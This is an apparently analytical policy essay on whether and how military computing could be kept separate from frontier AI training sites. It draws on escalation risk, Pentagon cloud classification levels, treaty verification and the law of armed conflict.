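Some computing systems can keep running after a data center is lost because they can be moved elsewhere. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Jesse Marks, a consultant cited by Semafor, recommends contracts that would let critical AI systems move to allied countries within minutes. With such arrangements, the loss of one site might barely affect an armed force. A frontier training run would be much harder to move, because its developer would need tens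 of thousands of free accelerators with fast links between them.

Suppose a rival destroys a building that holds both a training run and a military planning tool. The training run stops for months. If the ministry keeps a second copy of the tool in another city, the planners lose the tool for only an hour. But if the only other machines cleared for secret work are already full, they may lose it for weeks. The military harm therefore depends on spare capacity as well as location. Good backups for military systems could achieve part of the purpose of separation without moving any computing to another site.

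Cyberattacks vary more in how many customers they affect. An intruder who corrupts one developer's training data can leave other customers unaffected, but one who shuts down the cooling affects everyone in the building. An intruder who takes over the cloud provider's management software might reach several buildings at once. Power plants also appear on the MAIM ladder, and one plant may supply both a training site and a military site many kilometers apart. In the UAE, AWS had to repair shared regional infrastructure as well as the damaged zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Using separate buildings would therefore help against a drone strike but would do little if the buildings lost infrastructure they share.

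### How the victim would interpret the damage

Acton's work on nuclear command explains why leaders might read a limited attack as the start of a larger one. The Gulf attacks hardly test whether this applies to AI, because the United States was already at war with Iran, Iran announced its reasons, and press reports describe the loss of banking and cloud services, not of command systems.

A more worrying case would begin during a peacetime crisis. Hackers working for one state shut down the cooling at a rival's data center to ruin a training run. The data center also runs the software that the rival's intelligence analysts use to search satellite images for missile launchers. Within an hour, the analysts can no longer search the images. Their leaders don't know that the training run was the target, and may well conclude that somebody is blinding them before an attack.

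If the building instead holds personnel files and maintenance records, losing them would be expensive and infuriating, but destroying them would be an unlikely way to start a war. Armed forces use frontier models mostly for reading, writing and planning, so much of the military work that shares a site with AI training may be similarly less alarming.

The premise that victims ignore intentions is therefore too strong. Leaders care a great deal about an attacker's intentions but can't observe them, so the less they know, the more they have to infer from the damage. This inference is most dangerous when the attack interrupts warning, intelligence or command. A government that can't separate everything could greatly reduce the risk by separating those functions first.

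### Whether the attacker would spare civilian sites

Separation helps only if an attacker wants to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Iran's list of 18 potential targets named companies rather than buildings, and it included Apple, Tesla and HP as well as the cloud providers. Ghalibaf's warning in October was broader, telling governments, funds and firms in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to the AI and data companies he accuses.

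By that standard, a data center that has never done military work is still a legitimate target if its owner sells AI to the Pentagon somewhere else. Moving the military work to another building would not address the objection. Dividing military and civilian work between separate companies might, but hyperscalers and AI developers would then have to give up either their military or their civilian customers.

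Iran's semi-official press has also used a narrower standard. Mehr News' *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure") argues that a data center loses its civilian immunity once its computing power serves military purposes as well as the economy. This resembles the laws of war, under which a civilian building can become a lawful target because of how it is used. On this view, a purely civilian data center should keep its protection. Yet the article also discusses Stargate UAE, the giant AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, as a potential target, and notes that it is not far from Al Dhafra air base, which hosts US forces. This suggests that an attacker could treat a data center's location alone as a connection to the military.

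A government that mainly wants to stop a training run has a much better reason to be careful, because damaging its rival's command systems gains it nothing and risks a war. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for a cautious great power conducting sabotage than for a country under bombardment that wants to retaliate. The premise also requires the attacker to believe that the sites are separate, and a public statement from its rival is unlikely to convince it.

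### Safer from attack, or safer to attack

Supporters of separation have three aims. Some want to protect civilian data centers from attack, some want to keep sabotage of AI training from affecting military command, and others mainly want inspectors to be able to check what AI developers are doing. All three groups can support the same policy for a while.

The conflict is sharpest between protecting civilian sites and protecting military command. Leaving aside the other costs of sabotage, such as sanctions, a rival has a reason to attack a training site when:

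value of stopping the run > chance of escalation × cost of escalation

Suppose, for illustration, that a wider war would do the rival 1,000 units of harm. If the training site also holds military systems, and attacking it has a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the rival will attack only to stop a training run that it expects to harm it by more than 50 units. If the military systems move elsewhere and the chance of war falls to 1 percent, that threshold falls to 10 units. By making an attack less risky, separation could give the rival reason to attack a run that it expects to harm it by 30 units, which it would otherwise have left alone.

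Supporters of MAIM may welcome this, because a threat that doesn't risk a major war is easier to believe, and a developer may hold back if it believes the threat. The company that owns the site, the people who work there and the state that hosts it have less reason to welcome it. As with the US satellites, the overall risk of war could rise or fall.

A state could avoid part of this problem by secretly moving its military systems away from the training site. A rival that still suspected military use would fear escalation, and if it attacked anyway, the victim would know that its command systems were intact. This would reduce the danger without revealing that the training site is safe to attack. But the secret might not last, since governments publish contracts and rivals have spies, and a secret move would be no use to inspectors.

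Hendrycks and colleagues propose another way to protect ordinary civilian computing. They want states to open their data centers to some form of inspection, so that a rival can sabotage a destabilizing project and spare sites that only run AI services for consumers. This requires separating training from everyday services, in addition to separating military from civilian work. The additional separation would be hard to maintain because many accelerators can do both training and everyday services.

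### The advice against sharing a site

Inspection is the aim that depends least on the four premises. Even if nobody attacked data centers, states that agreed to limit AI training would still want to check that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical access can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit a data center, count the accelerators and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. The paper therefore advises against putting AI data centers in the same place as other kinds of computing or sensitive military facilities.

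Separating military computing from AI computing makes inspection easier. An inspector who walks past a military server room may learn something about it, so the host will restrict the visit or refuse it. The host could then use any closed room to hide the computing that the inspector came to find. Non-AI computers are less sensitive, but they add racks, cables and power draw that someone has to account for.

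Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. In an appendix on best practices, they advise readers to "Keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible", a wording that allows many exceptions. Their main proposals are meant to work even if armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty covers that work too. The proposals include installing special verification devices in data centers and building a data center that both sides have checked, where computers could test claims about secret work without revealing it.

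If those devices worked and both sides trusted them, inspectors would have less need for separate sites. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computing done in data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, separation is a low-tech substitute. But separation is slow if the buildings don't exist yet, so a government that waited to see whether the devices would work could end up with neither working devices nor separate sites.

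Making a site easier to inspect can also make it easier to attack. A declaration gives rivals its location, and a successful inspection shows them that a strike would do no direct military damage. In response to the Iranian attacks, the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus over several places, with underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to Reuters. This could protect the campus against drones, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and less of the campus would be visible to satellites.

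Fortifying a data center could even alarm other powers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumors of a fortified data center may convince rivals that a state is preparing to build superintelligence behind its defenses, and they want governments to agree not to build such sites. The UAE has a simpler reason to want thick walls, but an intelligence agency could only guess at that reason from a satellite image of the construction.

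## What separation could mean, and how much of it exists

A proposal to separate military computing from AI training needs to specify the kind of separation, because two customers can be separate while sharing a processor, and two campuses a hundred kilometers apart can depend on the same power station. US government agencies have detailed rules on separation because they have rented computing from commercial cloud companies for more than a decade. They wrote those rules to protect secrets, so the rules only partly fit the needs of arms control.

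### Degrees of separation

The weakest form of separation is a software partition. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and encryption stops one customer from reading another's stored data. Large AI jobs usually occupy whole accelerators, so they are separated mostly in the network, the storage and the software that assigns jobs to machines.

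With dedicated machines, the provider reserves servers, storage and network equipment for one customer or group of customers. The machines may still stand in a locked cage a few meters from another customer's. A dedicated building adds separate walls and usually separate cooling. A dedicated campus with its own power supply also avoids sharing a substation, which steps down high-voltage electricity for the site.

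Separation by operator and staff depends on who runs the computers and who has the passwords, and a state can combine it with any of the physical arrangements. For example, one company may run two distant campuses with the same engineers and software updates, while two rival companies may rent halls in the same building.

| Kind of separation | What an attacker could still hit by accident | What a foreign observer could see |
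|---|---|---|
| Software partition on shared machines | Both kinds of work, through the servers, the network or the building | Nothing, since both run on the same hardware |
| Dedicated machines in a shared building | Power, cooling, the building itself, perhaps the provider's management software | Nothing from outside; a visitor might notice a cage or a guarded door |
| Dedicated building on a shared campus | The neighboring building, through a near miss or fire; shared power, water and cables | A building, perhaps with its own fence, but not its purpose |
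| Dedicated campus and power supply | The regional grid, long-distance cables, shared software and staff | A distinct site with its own power lines or plant; its purpose only if the owner declares it or somebody leaks it |
| Separate operator and staff | Whatever the two operators share physically, or buy from the same supplier | Company names, contracts and job advertisements, where these are public |

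The last two columns are deductions from how data centers work, and a particular site could do better or worse. They suggest that distance protects much more against bombs than against hackers, who may get into both campuses through the company's management software. Distance also does little to help outside observers, because a satellite can show that a building stands alone but not whether the accelerators inside serve military or commercial customers.

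### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, sorts military data into "impact levels" and sets rules for the cloud services that may hold each. DISA's guide for cloud companies, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), uses levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 covers information that the Pentagon has cleared for release and other low-risk material, and members of the public may use the same cloud. Level 4 covers sensitive but unclassified information, including data "used in direct support of military or contingency operations". A company may hold level 4 data on hardware shared among customers if the software partition is strong.

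The guide contradicts itself on Level 5, which covers more sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems. One passage allows a software partition for all unclassified levels. Another requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, and according to a note, the section is under review. This should concern anyone drafting a treaty, because even a single government writing rules for its own suppliers has not settled what "separate" means for these systems.

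Level 6, for information classified up to Secret, is much stricter. The company must use dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work. That infrastructure and the systems that manage it form a closed environment, which users reach through the military's Secret network or other approved circuits. Customers outside the federal government must be on physically separate equipment. Defense and other federal agencies may share machines, separated only by software.

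Level 6 does not clearly require a separate building. DISA treats some equipment in commercial data centers as "virtually on-premises", meaning inside the department's own fence line for security purposes. It can stand in a cage, a room or even locked cabinets if it has its own management systems, a record of everyone who enters and leaves, and cameras covering the space from outside. Classified systems may need extra protection. On this reading, a Secret cloud could sit in a commercial building, which would put it in the second row of the table. Its equipment would also look ordinary, because DISA expects level 6 equipment to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells commercially.

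Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for the military offices that use these services, stops at level 6 and leaves missions above Secret to other policies. The rules for level 7 are presumably at least as strict as those for level 6, but DISA's two guides do not set them.

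The levels are also a poor guide to how escalatory an attack on a data center would be. Their standard controls specify how well a service must protect data against disclosure and tampering, but each military customer's contract sets the requirements for availability, meaning whether the service keeps running. An attack on a data center mainly threatens availability. In the first week of a war, losing an unclassified logistics system at level 4 could do far more harm than losing a Secret archive that nobody needs for months.

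### Classified cloud regions and the contracts behind them

Hyperscalers meet the stricter rules by building whole cloud regions for government. Amazon opened its first region for Top Secret work in 2014. AWS describes it as the first "air-gapped" commercial cloud (one with no connection to outside networks) accredited for classified work. Amazon opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level. AWS (2025) advertises the newest, AWS Secret-West, partly as a backup in case of disaster. Microsoft has three regions for Secret data, more than 500 miles apart and run by cleared US citizens, according to its *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

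These regions make the armed forces less dependent on any one site, so an accidental hit on one would do less military harm. They are also physically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, as Heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* notes. But separate equipment can still be close to commercial equipment, and neither company's description rules out a shared campus or substation.

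In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, starting construction in 2026. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, but Amazon did not specify the split. That is more than the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking. The new capacity will be spread over several regions and will serve civilian agencies too, but it is large enough that military computing can no longer be assumed to be small. Amazon is also offering its government customers tools for both training and running models.

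The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract that lets its offices order services from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon at every level of classification. The four companies were awarded the contract in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Actual spending is much lower. A DISA official told DefenseScoop that the department had awarded over $3 billion in orders, while Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports $1 billion obligated, citing the data firm GovTribe. The two figures may be compatible, since an order can be worth more than the government has committed to it so far. Amazon received 55 percent of the $1 billion and Microsoft 28 percent.

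The successor contract for the hyperscalers is capped at $21.6 billion and can run for up to ten years. The Pentagon asked for bids by October 6, 2026. A companion contract, planned for 2027, would add smaller companies and what DISA calls "non-hyperscale" infrastructure. If smaller firms bring their own data centers, a state that wanted to declare every site doing military work would have to keep a longer list that changes more often.

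DISA's rules are also relevant to Iran's justification for striking Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. Companies must keep Pentagon data in the United States or its territories unless the data is on the department's own premises or an authorizing official permits another location. Temporary copies of nonsensitive material are exempt. Ordinary Pentagon systems would therefore have needed special permission to be in Dubai or Bahrain. This makes it less likely that the US military used those buildings heavily, but it doesn't rule it out, and the rules don't address allied forces.

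### The agreements of May 2026

Until recently, the classified regions mostly held ordinary software. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would put frontier AI there as well. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The stated purposes are to combine data faster, improve situational awareness and support troops' decisions.

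Breaking Defense reports that the statement gave no starting dates or payments, and that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling details. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, raises the question of how much the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. A foreign government is unlikely to learn much from official announcements if a US senator has to ask for this information.

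The list of companies also leaves out some military use. Anthropic is missing because of its dispute with the administration, although its Claude model was already running on classified networks as part of Maven. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

The agreements put military use of frontier models on equipment that commercial customers cannot share, which is a stricter separation than running those models in an ordinary cloud region. But several of the eight companies also build or train frontier models, so the same firms now do both military work and frontier development, often with related models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he wanted several suppliers so that the department would not depend on one. That is sensible purchasing, but it also means a rival could regard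 more companies as part of the US war effort.

### Weapons laboratories and Chinese practice

The US nuclear weapons laboratories separate their computing more visibly. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan is a government machine at a government site. Its location, speed and power draw are public, and only the work it does is secret. This makes it close to what arms controllers call an exempt facility, a military site that a state has declared but inspectors may not examine.

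El Capitan does not separate AI from weapons work, however, since the laboratory plans to run both on it. Attacking it to stop the AI project would damage a machine that helps maintain the nuclear arsenal, and the victim would have good reason to take that badly. El Capitan is too small to be an obvious target for anyone worried about frontier training, but a much larger laboratory machine with the same mixture of jobs would be a serious problem for the separation proposal.

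How strictly China separates military from civilian computing is uncertain, and American practice is no guide to it. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology, which makes shared computing plausible. But the policy is an aim, and it does not establish whether a given Chinese cloud region does military work or whether the People's Liberation Army keeps its classified systems in its own buildings. China also has secrets to keep, so it may separate its classified computing as strictly as the United States does.

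### Hidden separation and visible separation

Separation for secrecy and separation to prevent escalation can use the same walls and cables, but they differ in who needs to know about them. A security officer is satisfied if outsiders can't tell which hall holds the Secret servers, and may prefer a building that looks like every other. Separation prevents escalation only if a rival planning to sabotage a training run knows which buildings to avoid and trusts that information.

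Present practice is mostly hidden. The trade publication MeriTalk notes that Amazon did not give locations for its new government facilities. The May agreements are public, and *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, repeats the eight names and the two network levels. But the department's statement doesn't connect any of those names to a building, so a foreign planner who wanted to spare the military's copy of a model would not know where it was.

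Contracts also require secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) bars a company from revealing nonpublic information about the department's "data processing activities or functions" to anyone without authorization. Amazon therefore could not declare a hall to Chinese inspectors on its own initiative, even if it thought this would make its other buildings safer.

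Some of what visible separation would require already exists. Cloud companies must give their military customers an up-to-date list of every place where their data might be. The JWCC work statement also requires the companies to give government inspectors access to their facilities and records, and to let official hacking teams test their systems by attacking them. At present only the companies' own government benefits from these declarations and intrusive inspections. The hard step would be persuading that government to share even part of the list with a rival.

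A government might be able to keep its military sites secret and declare only which sites train frontier models, promising that those sites hold no military systems. A careful saboteur would then know where it could strike without hitting military computers, although an attack on shared power lines might still disrupt those computers. An inspector would be less satisfied, because the secret sites might also contain a frontier training run.

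### Three cases

**A classified hall inside a commercial campus.** The hall has its own servers, network, cleared staff and guarded door, while the AI developer trains a model in the next hall. The separation may be excellent by DISA's standards. The air gap should also keep malicious code in the developer's training software from spreading to the hall's network, which protects against some kinds of sabotage. It does not protect against a drone attack or a burst cooling pipe. The rival cannot see the hall from outside, and an inspector will be refused entry. A state could call this hall separate in good faith even though the two kinds of work remain closely entangled.

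**A dedicated military campus fed by the same substation.** The military computers are a few kilometers from the training site, so a missile aimed at one should spare the other. But a rival may prefer to attack the substation, because cutting the power stops a training run without destroying any buildings. That would also cut power to the military campus.

The outcome depends on backup power. A large diesel generator typically supplies two or three megawatts. About a dozen could power a computer the size of El Capitan, while New Carlisle would need around 400. The smaller military site could plausibly keep running while the training site shut down, which is what supporters of separation want. If military AI sites grow to hundreds of megawatts, generators would be a much less plausible backup, and a site would need its own power line or plant. Satellite images could show the line or plant,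 but not whether a site's generators had enough fuel for a day or a month.

**An army's payroll in an ordinary cloud region.** Payroll records contain personal details, so under US rules they would probably fall at level 4, where a software partition can be enough. This is the weakest separation in the table, but the danger is small because losing personnel files is unlikely to start a war.

If separation means that no military customer may use a civilian site, even an army's payroll would have to move. One forgotten personnel database would break that rule, and an enemy looking for an excuse could call the whole cloud region a military target. A rule limited to warning, intelligence and command systems would let the payroll stay, but a verifier can't tell a salary table from a target list inside an encrypted virtual machine. A simpler rule would cover only the sites that train frontier models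 and bar all military work from them, including payroll. The army could keep its payroll in any other region, and inspectors would have no reason to look for it there.

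## Is a frontier training run itself a military activity?

A rule that bars military work from sites that train frontier models makes sense only if the training itself isn't military work. If every frontier run counts as military, a state could still keep its warning and command systems elsewhere, but it could no longer offer rivals a set of civilian training sites to inspect. In a war, the training itself could make those sites targets.

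Governments have not agreed on what would make a run military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a country's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition combines who makes a model with who uses it, and the two can be different. For example, a company may train a model without military involvement and sell it to an army a year later.

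### Five tests and four cases

Any of these four runs could use the same chips for the same three months:

- A company trains a general-purpose model and has no defense customer.
- A company trains a similar model and licenses it to an army six months after the run.
- A company trains a model on government land, with public money or a guaranteed supply of power.
- A state agency trains its own model on classified data.

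The table applies five possible tests to each. The answers are judgments, and details of a real contract could change some of them.

| Test | Company, no defense customer | Company, later license to an army | Company on government land | State agency, classified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds or controls the run | Civilian | Civilian | Unclear | Military, if the agency does defense or intelligence work |
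| Stated purpose | Civilian | Civilian during the run | Depends on the terms of the public support | Military, or secret |
| Training data | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | Probably military |
| Capabilities of the model | Potentially military | Potentially military | Potentially military | Potentially military |
| Later use | Civilian so far | Military from the license onward | Unknown | Probably military |

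Only the state run is classified in much the same way under every test, and even there the test of control has a gap. Lawrence Livermore's plan to train AI assistants on classified data is a real example, though probably far smaller than a frontier run. The laboratory designs nuclear warheads but belongs to the US Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, so it might not count as a military institution under a strict reading of Fujimoto and Benz's definition.

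For the company on government land, the type of support matters more than the amount. A lease gives the government little say over what the chips do, but a clause that lets officials take over the chips in an emergency gives it a lot. Land can also affect a site's legal status. *Chapter 4* of the Government of Canada's guidance on the law of armed conflict lists bases among the things that are military by nature, so a data center inside an air base would be more likely to count as military than one on a disused government farm.

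A developer's stated purpose is the easiest test of whether a training run is military to apply, and also the easiest to manipulate. A company has reason to describe a run as vital to national security when it seeks public support and as work on a better office assistant when it talks to customers, and both descriptions may be honest.

The three company runs would probably use similar training data, mostly public text, licensed material and computer code. Classified data is a warning sign, but a government may keep data secret without planning to use it for fighting. An agency might, for example, train on secret assessments of a foreign epidemic. A developer could also train a targeting model without classified data, using only satellite images that anyone can buy.

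A capability test cannot distinguish between the four runs. If the finished models are equally good at finding software flaws, they would be equally useful to a cyber command. Under such a test, either every run above some level of ability counts as military or none does.

Only later use distinguishes the first two runs. They are physically identical until somebody signs the license, so an inspector at both sites would see no difference. Military use of a model can also be hard to end once it has begun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk but kept its Claude model in US military systems for up to six months, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes.

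Claude also shows how quickly the first case can stop applying. A developer that has licensed one model to an army can expect the army to want the next one, so its next run has a likely military user from the start. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were all on the Pentagon's list of suppliers in May 2026, so frontier runs with no defense customer are probably becoming rare among American companies.

### Why a rival might treat every run as military

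The best argument for treating every frontier training run as military is that a rival that waits for proof of military use will get it too late to stop the run. Training is slow and hard to hide, but fine-tuning the trained model or copying its weights into a military system is quick and needs far fewer chips.

Developers can create a military capability without intending to. A model that becomes good at repairing software also becomes better at finding flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic built Claude as a general-purpose model, and it proved useful for Maven's targeting work.

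*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons to the list of dangers. It also includes the risk that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and reward whoever strikes first. These are forecasts, but military planners routinely act on forecasts about a rival's next weapon.

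Officials have described AI training in military terms too. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports, wrote in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* that access to these chips for AI training has "the potential to enable military-intelligence and weapons of mass destruction" uses in China and other listed countries. If US officials believe this about Chinese training runs, they should not be surprised if Chinese officials view American ones the same way.

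People from the industry have used similar language, as Schmidt and Wang did when they helped model MAIM on nuclear deterrence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards went further in spring 2026, calling American technology and AI companies "the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets" and therefore legitimate targets, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026).

BIS had export controls to justify, Schmidt and Wang a national strategy, and the Guards their attacks. Their statements are therefore better evidence of how governments will interpret a rival's training run than of what happens inside a given data center, for which they are poor evidence. Any method of separating military computing from AI training has to convince governments that think this way.

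Still, the argument shows only that a training run may be dangerous, not that it is military. A badly built dam can flood a city downstream, and the neighboring country may reasonably demand to inspect it, but that doesn't make the dam a weapon. A state could likewise want limits on frontier training, or even prepare to sabotage it, without believing that a military was involved.

### Why military uses may not be enough

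On one view, frontier models are a general-purpose technology, like electricity and computers, and they help with military planning because they help with planning in general. Armed forces use electricity for nearly everything they do, but supplying a barracks doesn't make a power company part of the army. Similarly, governments have restricted exports of the fastest computers for decades, partly because weapons designers want them, without treating every computer room as a military site.

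Private ownership of the industry supports this view. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. Military use also appears small relative to the sites. Even if the earlier estimate of a hundred H100s for the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" is a hundred times too low, that inference would have occupied less than 2 percent of New Carlisle.

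If possible military use makes a training run military, the same reasoning covers the chip factory, the power station and the university that trained the engineers. A definition that broad wouldn't help anyone decide which sites to inspect.

The electricity comparison is imperfect because a training run ten times larger may produce a model that can do something no earlier model could, whereas a power station that doubles its output only produces more electricity. In this respect, AI training is closer to making chemicals or enriching uranium, where what a plant makes and how much can turn an ordinary business into a weapons program.

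A typical commercial training run is better described as non-military, but the argument for calling runs military better describes what a rival fears. An agreement doesn't have to settle which description is right. Most existing rules either avoid using "military" as a dividing line or use it for a much narrower purpose than deciding what is dangerous.

### Chemicals, uranium and purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed test of purpose, which arms controllers call the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals are weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from National Authority CWC, the Indian body that carries out the treaty.

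The test exists because of chemicals such as chlorine and phosgene. Armies used both as weapons in the First World War, and both are now ingredients in many commercial products, according to *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the organization that oversees the treaty. Listing chlorine as a weapon would have severely disrupted ordinary industry, but leaving it out would have allowed an army to fill shells with it. Chlorine was later used as a weapon again, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, even though it remains in very wide industrial use.

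Chemical inspectors can check a stated purpose against the size of the stock. Two tons of chlorine is plausible for a small waterworks, but 2,000 tons would need an explanation. The same check works badly for frontier models. A company that says it is training a general-purpose assistant can justify almost any amount of computing, whether 10^27 operations or 10^28, because customers will usually pay for a better assistant.

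The Convention also bans chemical weapons rather than all military use of chemicals. Armies may still use chemicals for purposes that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. An AI agreement could similarly ban a few specific activities, such as training a model specifically to attack power grids, whether or not the developer is military. Inspectors would then have to find evidence of that specific intention within a very large training run.

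The test for nuclear enrichment is more physical. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these, and reaching 5 percent already takes well over half the work of reaching 90. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore measure how much uranium is present and how far the plant has enriched it, without having to decide what its managers intend. The agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

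AI weights have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. Fujimoto and Benz write that nuclear verification relies on measurements that experts can repeat against an objective standard, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful results before they happen. Inspectors could try to measure the number of operations in a training run, but a larger number doesn't reliably indicate a military model, because a small model trained to find targets may be far more military than a huge one trained to answer questions.

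A military label can also reduce inspection under nuclear safeguards. The standard agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from routine safeguards to fuel a military submarine. If an AI agreement exempted military training runs in the same way, a state that wanted to keep its largest run private would have a reason to call it military.

### Europe's exclusion and America's export rule

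The EU AI Act has such an exemption for AI systems that are marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells a model to both the public and an army remains within the Act for its public business, although the army's own use can fall outside it. The company on government land would also remain within the Act if it had civilian customers. Only the state agency's model could be fully exempt, if the agency kept it for defense work.

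The Act uses a different test for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose risks to society as a whole, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a run will exceed that threshold. This applies even before anyone has decided who the customers will be. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and every model in the earlier table of training runs exceeds it.

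BIS has tried to apply a test of a model's later use before training begins. American exporters may need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will train models for companies headquartered in China or another listed country, and that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so the requirement can apply without proof such as a signed contract with a foreign army. BIS also forbids companies from deliberately avoiding information that would reveal a violation.

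This rule is useful because it replaces a question about an unknowable future with one a company can investigate today. It also depends heavily on nationality. BIS can blacklist a foreign firm for training models on behalf of a Chinese company if those models "could support" such uses, even if the firm has broken no rule. That is close to a pure capability test. No rival would accept an agreement that classified American runs as commercial and Chinese runs of the same size as military.

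### When a data center becomes a military objective

The law of war defines a military objective in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use" and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this definition as universally accepted.

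"Use" means what the armed forces are doing with the object now, and "purpose" means how they will use it in future. Purpose matters more for a data center that trains models. The Just Security analysis includes training and updating military AI among the activities that can make a data center a lawful target. On that reading, a data center that has finished training a commercial model doesn't become a target just because an army later licenses or deploys the model, unless the site still does military work or the army plans to use the site.

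Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of future use an attacker needs. Just Security's analysis treats the contract between Amazon and the Pentagon as irrelevant by itself. The damaged building must serve the military, or the attacker must be nearly certain that it will. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two scholars at the US Military Academy, is more permissive. It accepts that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough before that use begins, and suggests that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify because of their capabilities.

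The gap is smaller than it looks, because a contract covering particular machines is much stronger evidence than a company's general relationship with the Pentagon. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026), considers any data center that supports the JWCC, the Pentagon's main cloud contract, a legitimate target because it is used "solely or primarily for military applications". His view is convincing for cloud regions that serve only the Pentagon, which the article describes before quoting him, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary region where one military office stores its payroll.

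Suppose war breaks out while a company is training the successor to a model that the enemy army already uses. The army probably intends to switch to the new version, so an attacker could argue that the run has a military purpose. The attacker would still have to show that stopping the run offers a definite advantage. If the run has three months left and the war seems likely to last five weeks, the new model may arrive too late to matter. But according to the US Defense Department's legal manual, the advantage need not be immediate, and nobody knows in the first week how long a war will last. The Lieber Institute article adds that destroying a valuable computer may bring little advantage if the enemy has several alternatives.

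A training run therefore has no fixed status under the law, and the same building can go from civilian to military objective within months. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a data center serving both civilians and armed forces may still be a legitimate target. States have a separate duty to keep military objectives away from civilians where they can.

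Under the law of war, on the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that an object is civilian. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default, treating a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its purpose is permitted. Each default is sensible in its setting, because bombing the wrong target kills people, while an inspector's mistake usually just delays a company. An AI agreement that borrowed the law of war's definition of a military objective would also borrow its presumption of civilian use, which favors anyone trying to hide military work.

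### A treaty that does not ask the question

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the size of training runs. Their draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require states to report those above 10^22, whether a company or a government does the training. It treats any unauthorized run that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developer claims. The draft would make every frontier run discussed here illegal, including the one with no defense customer.

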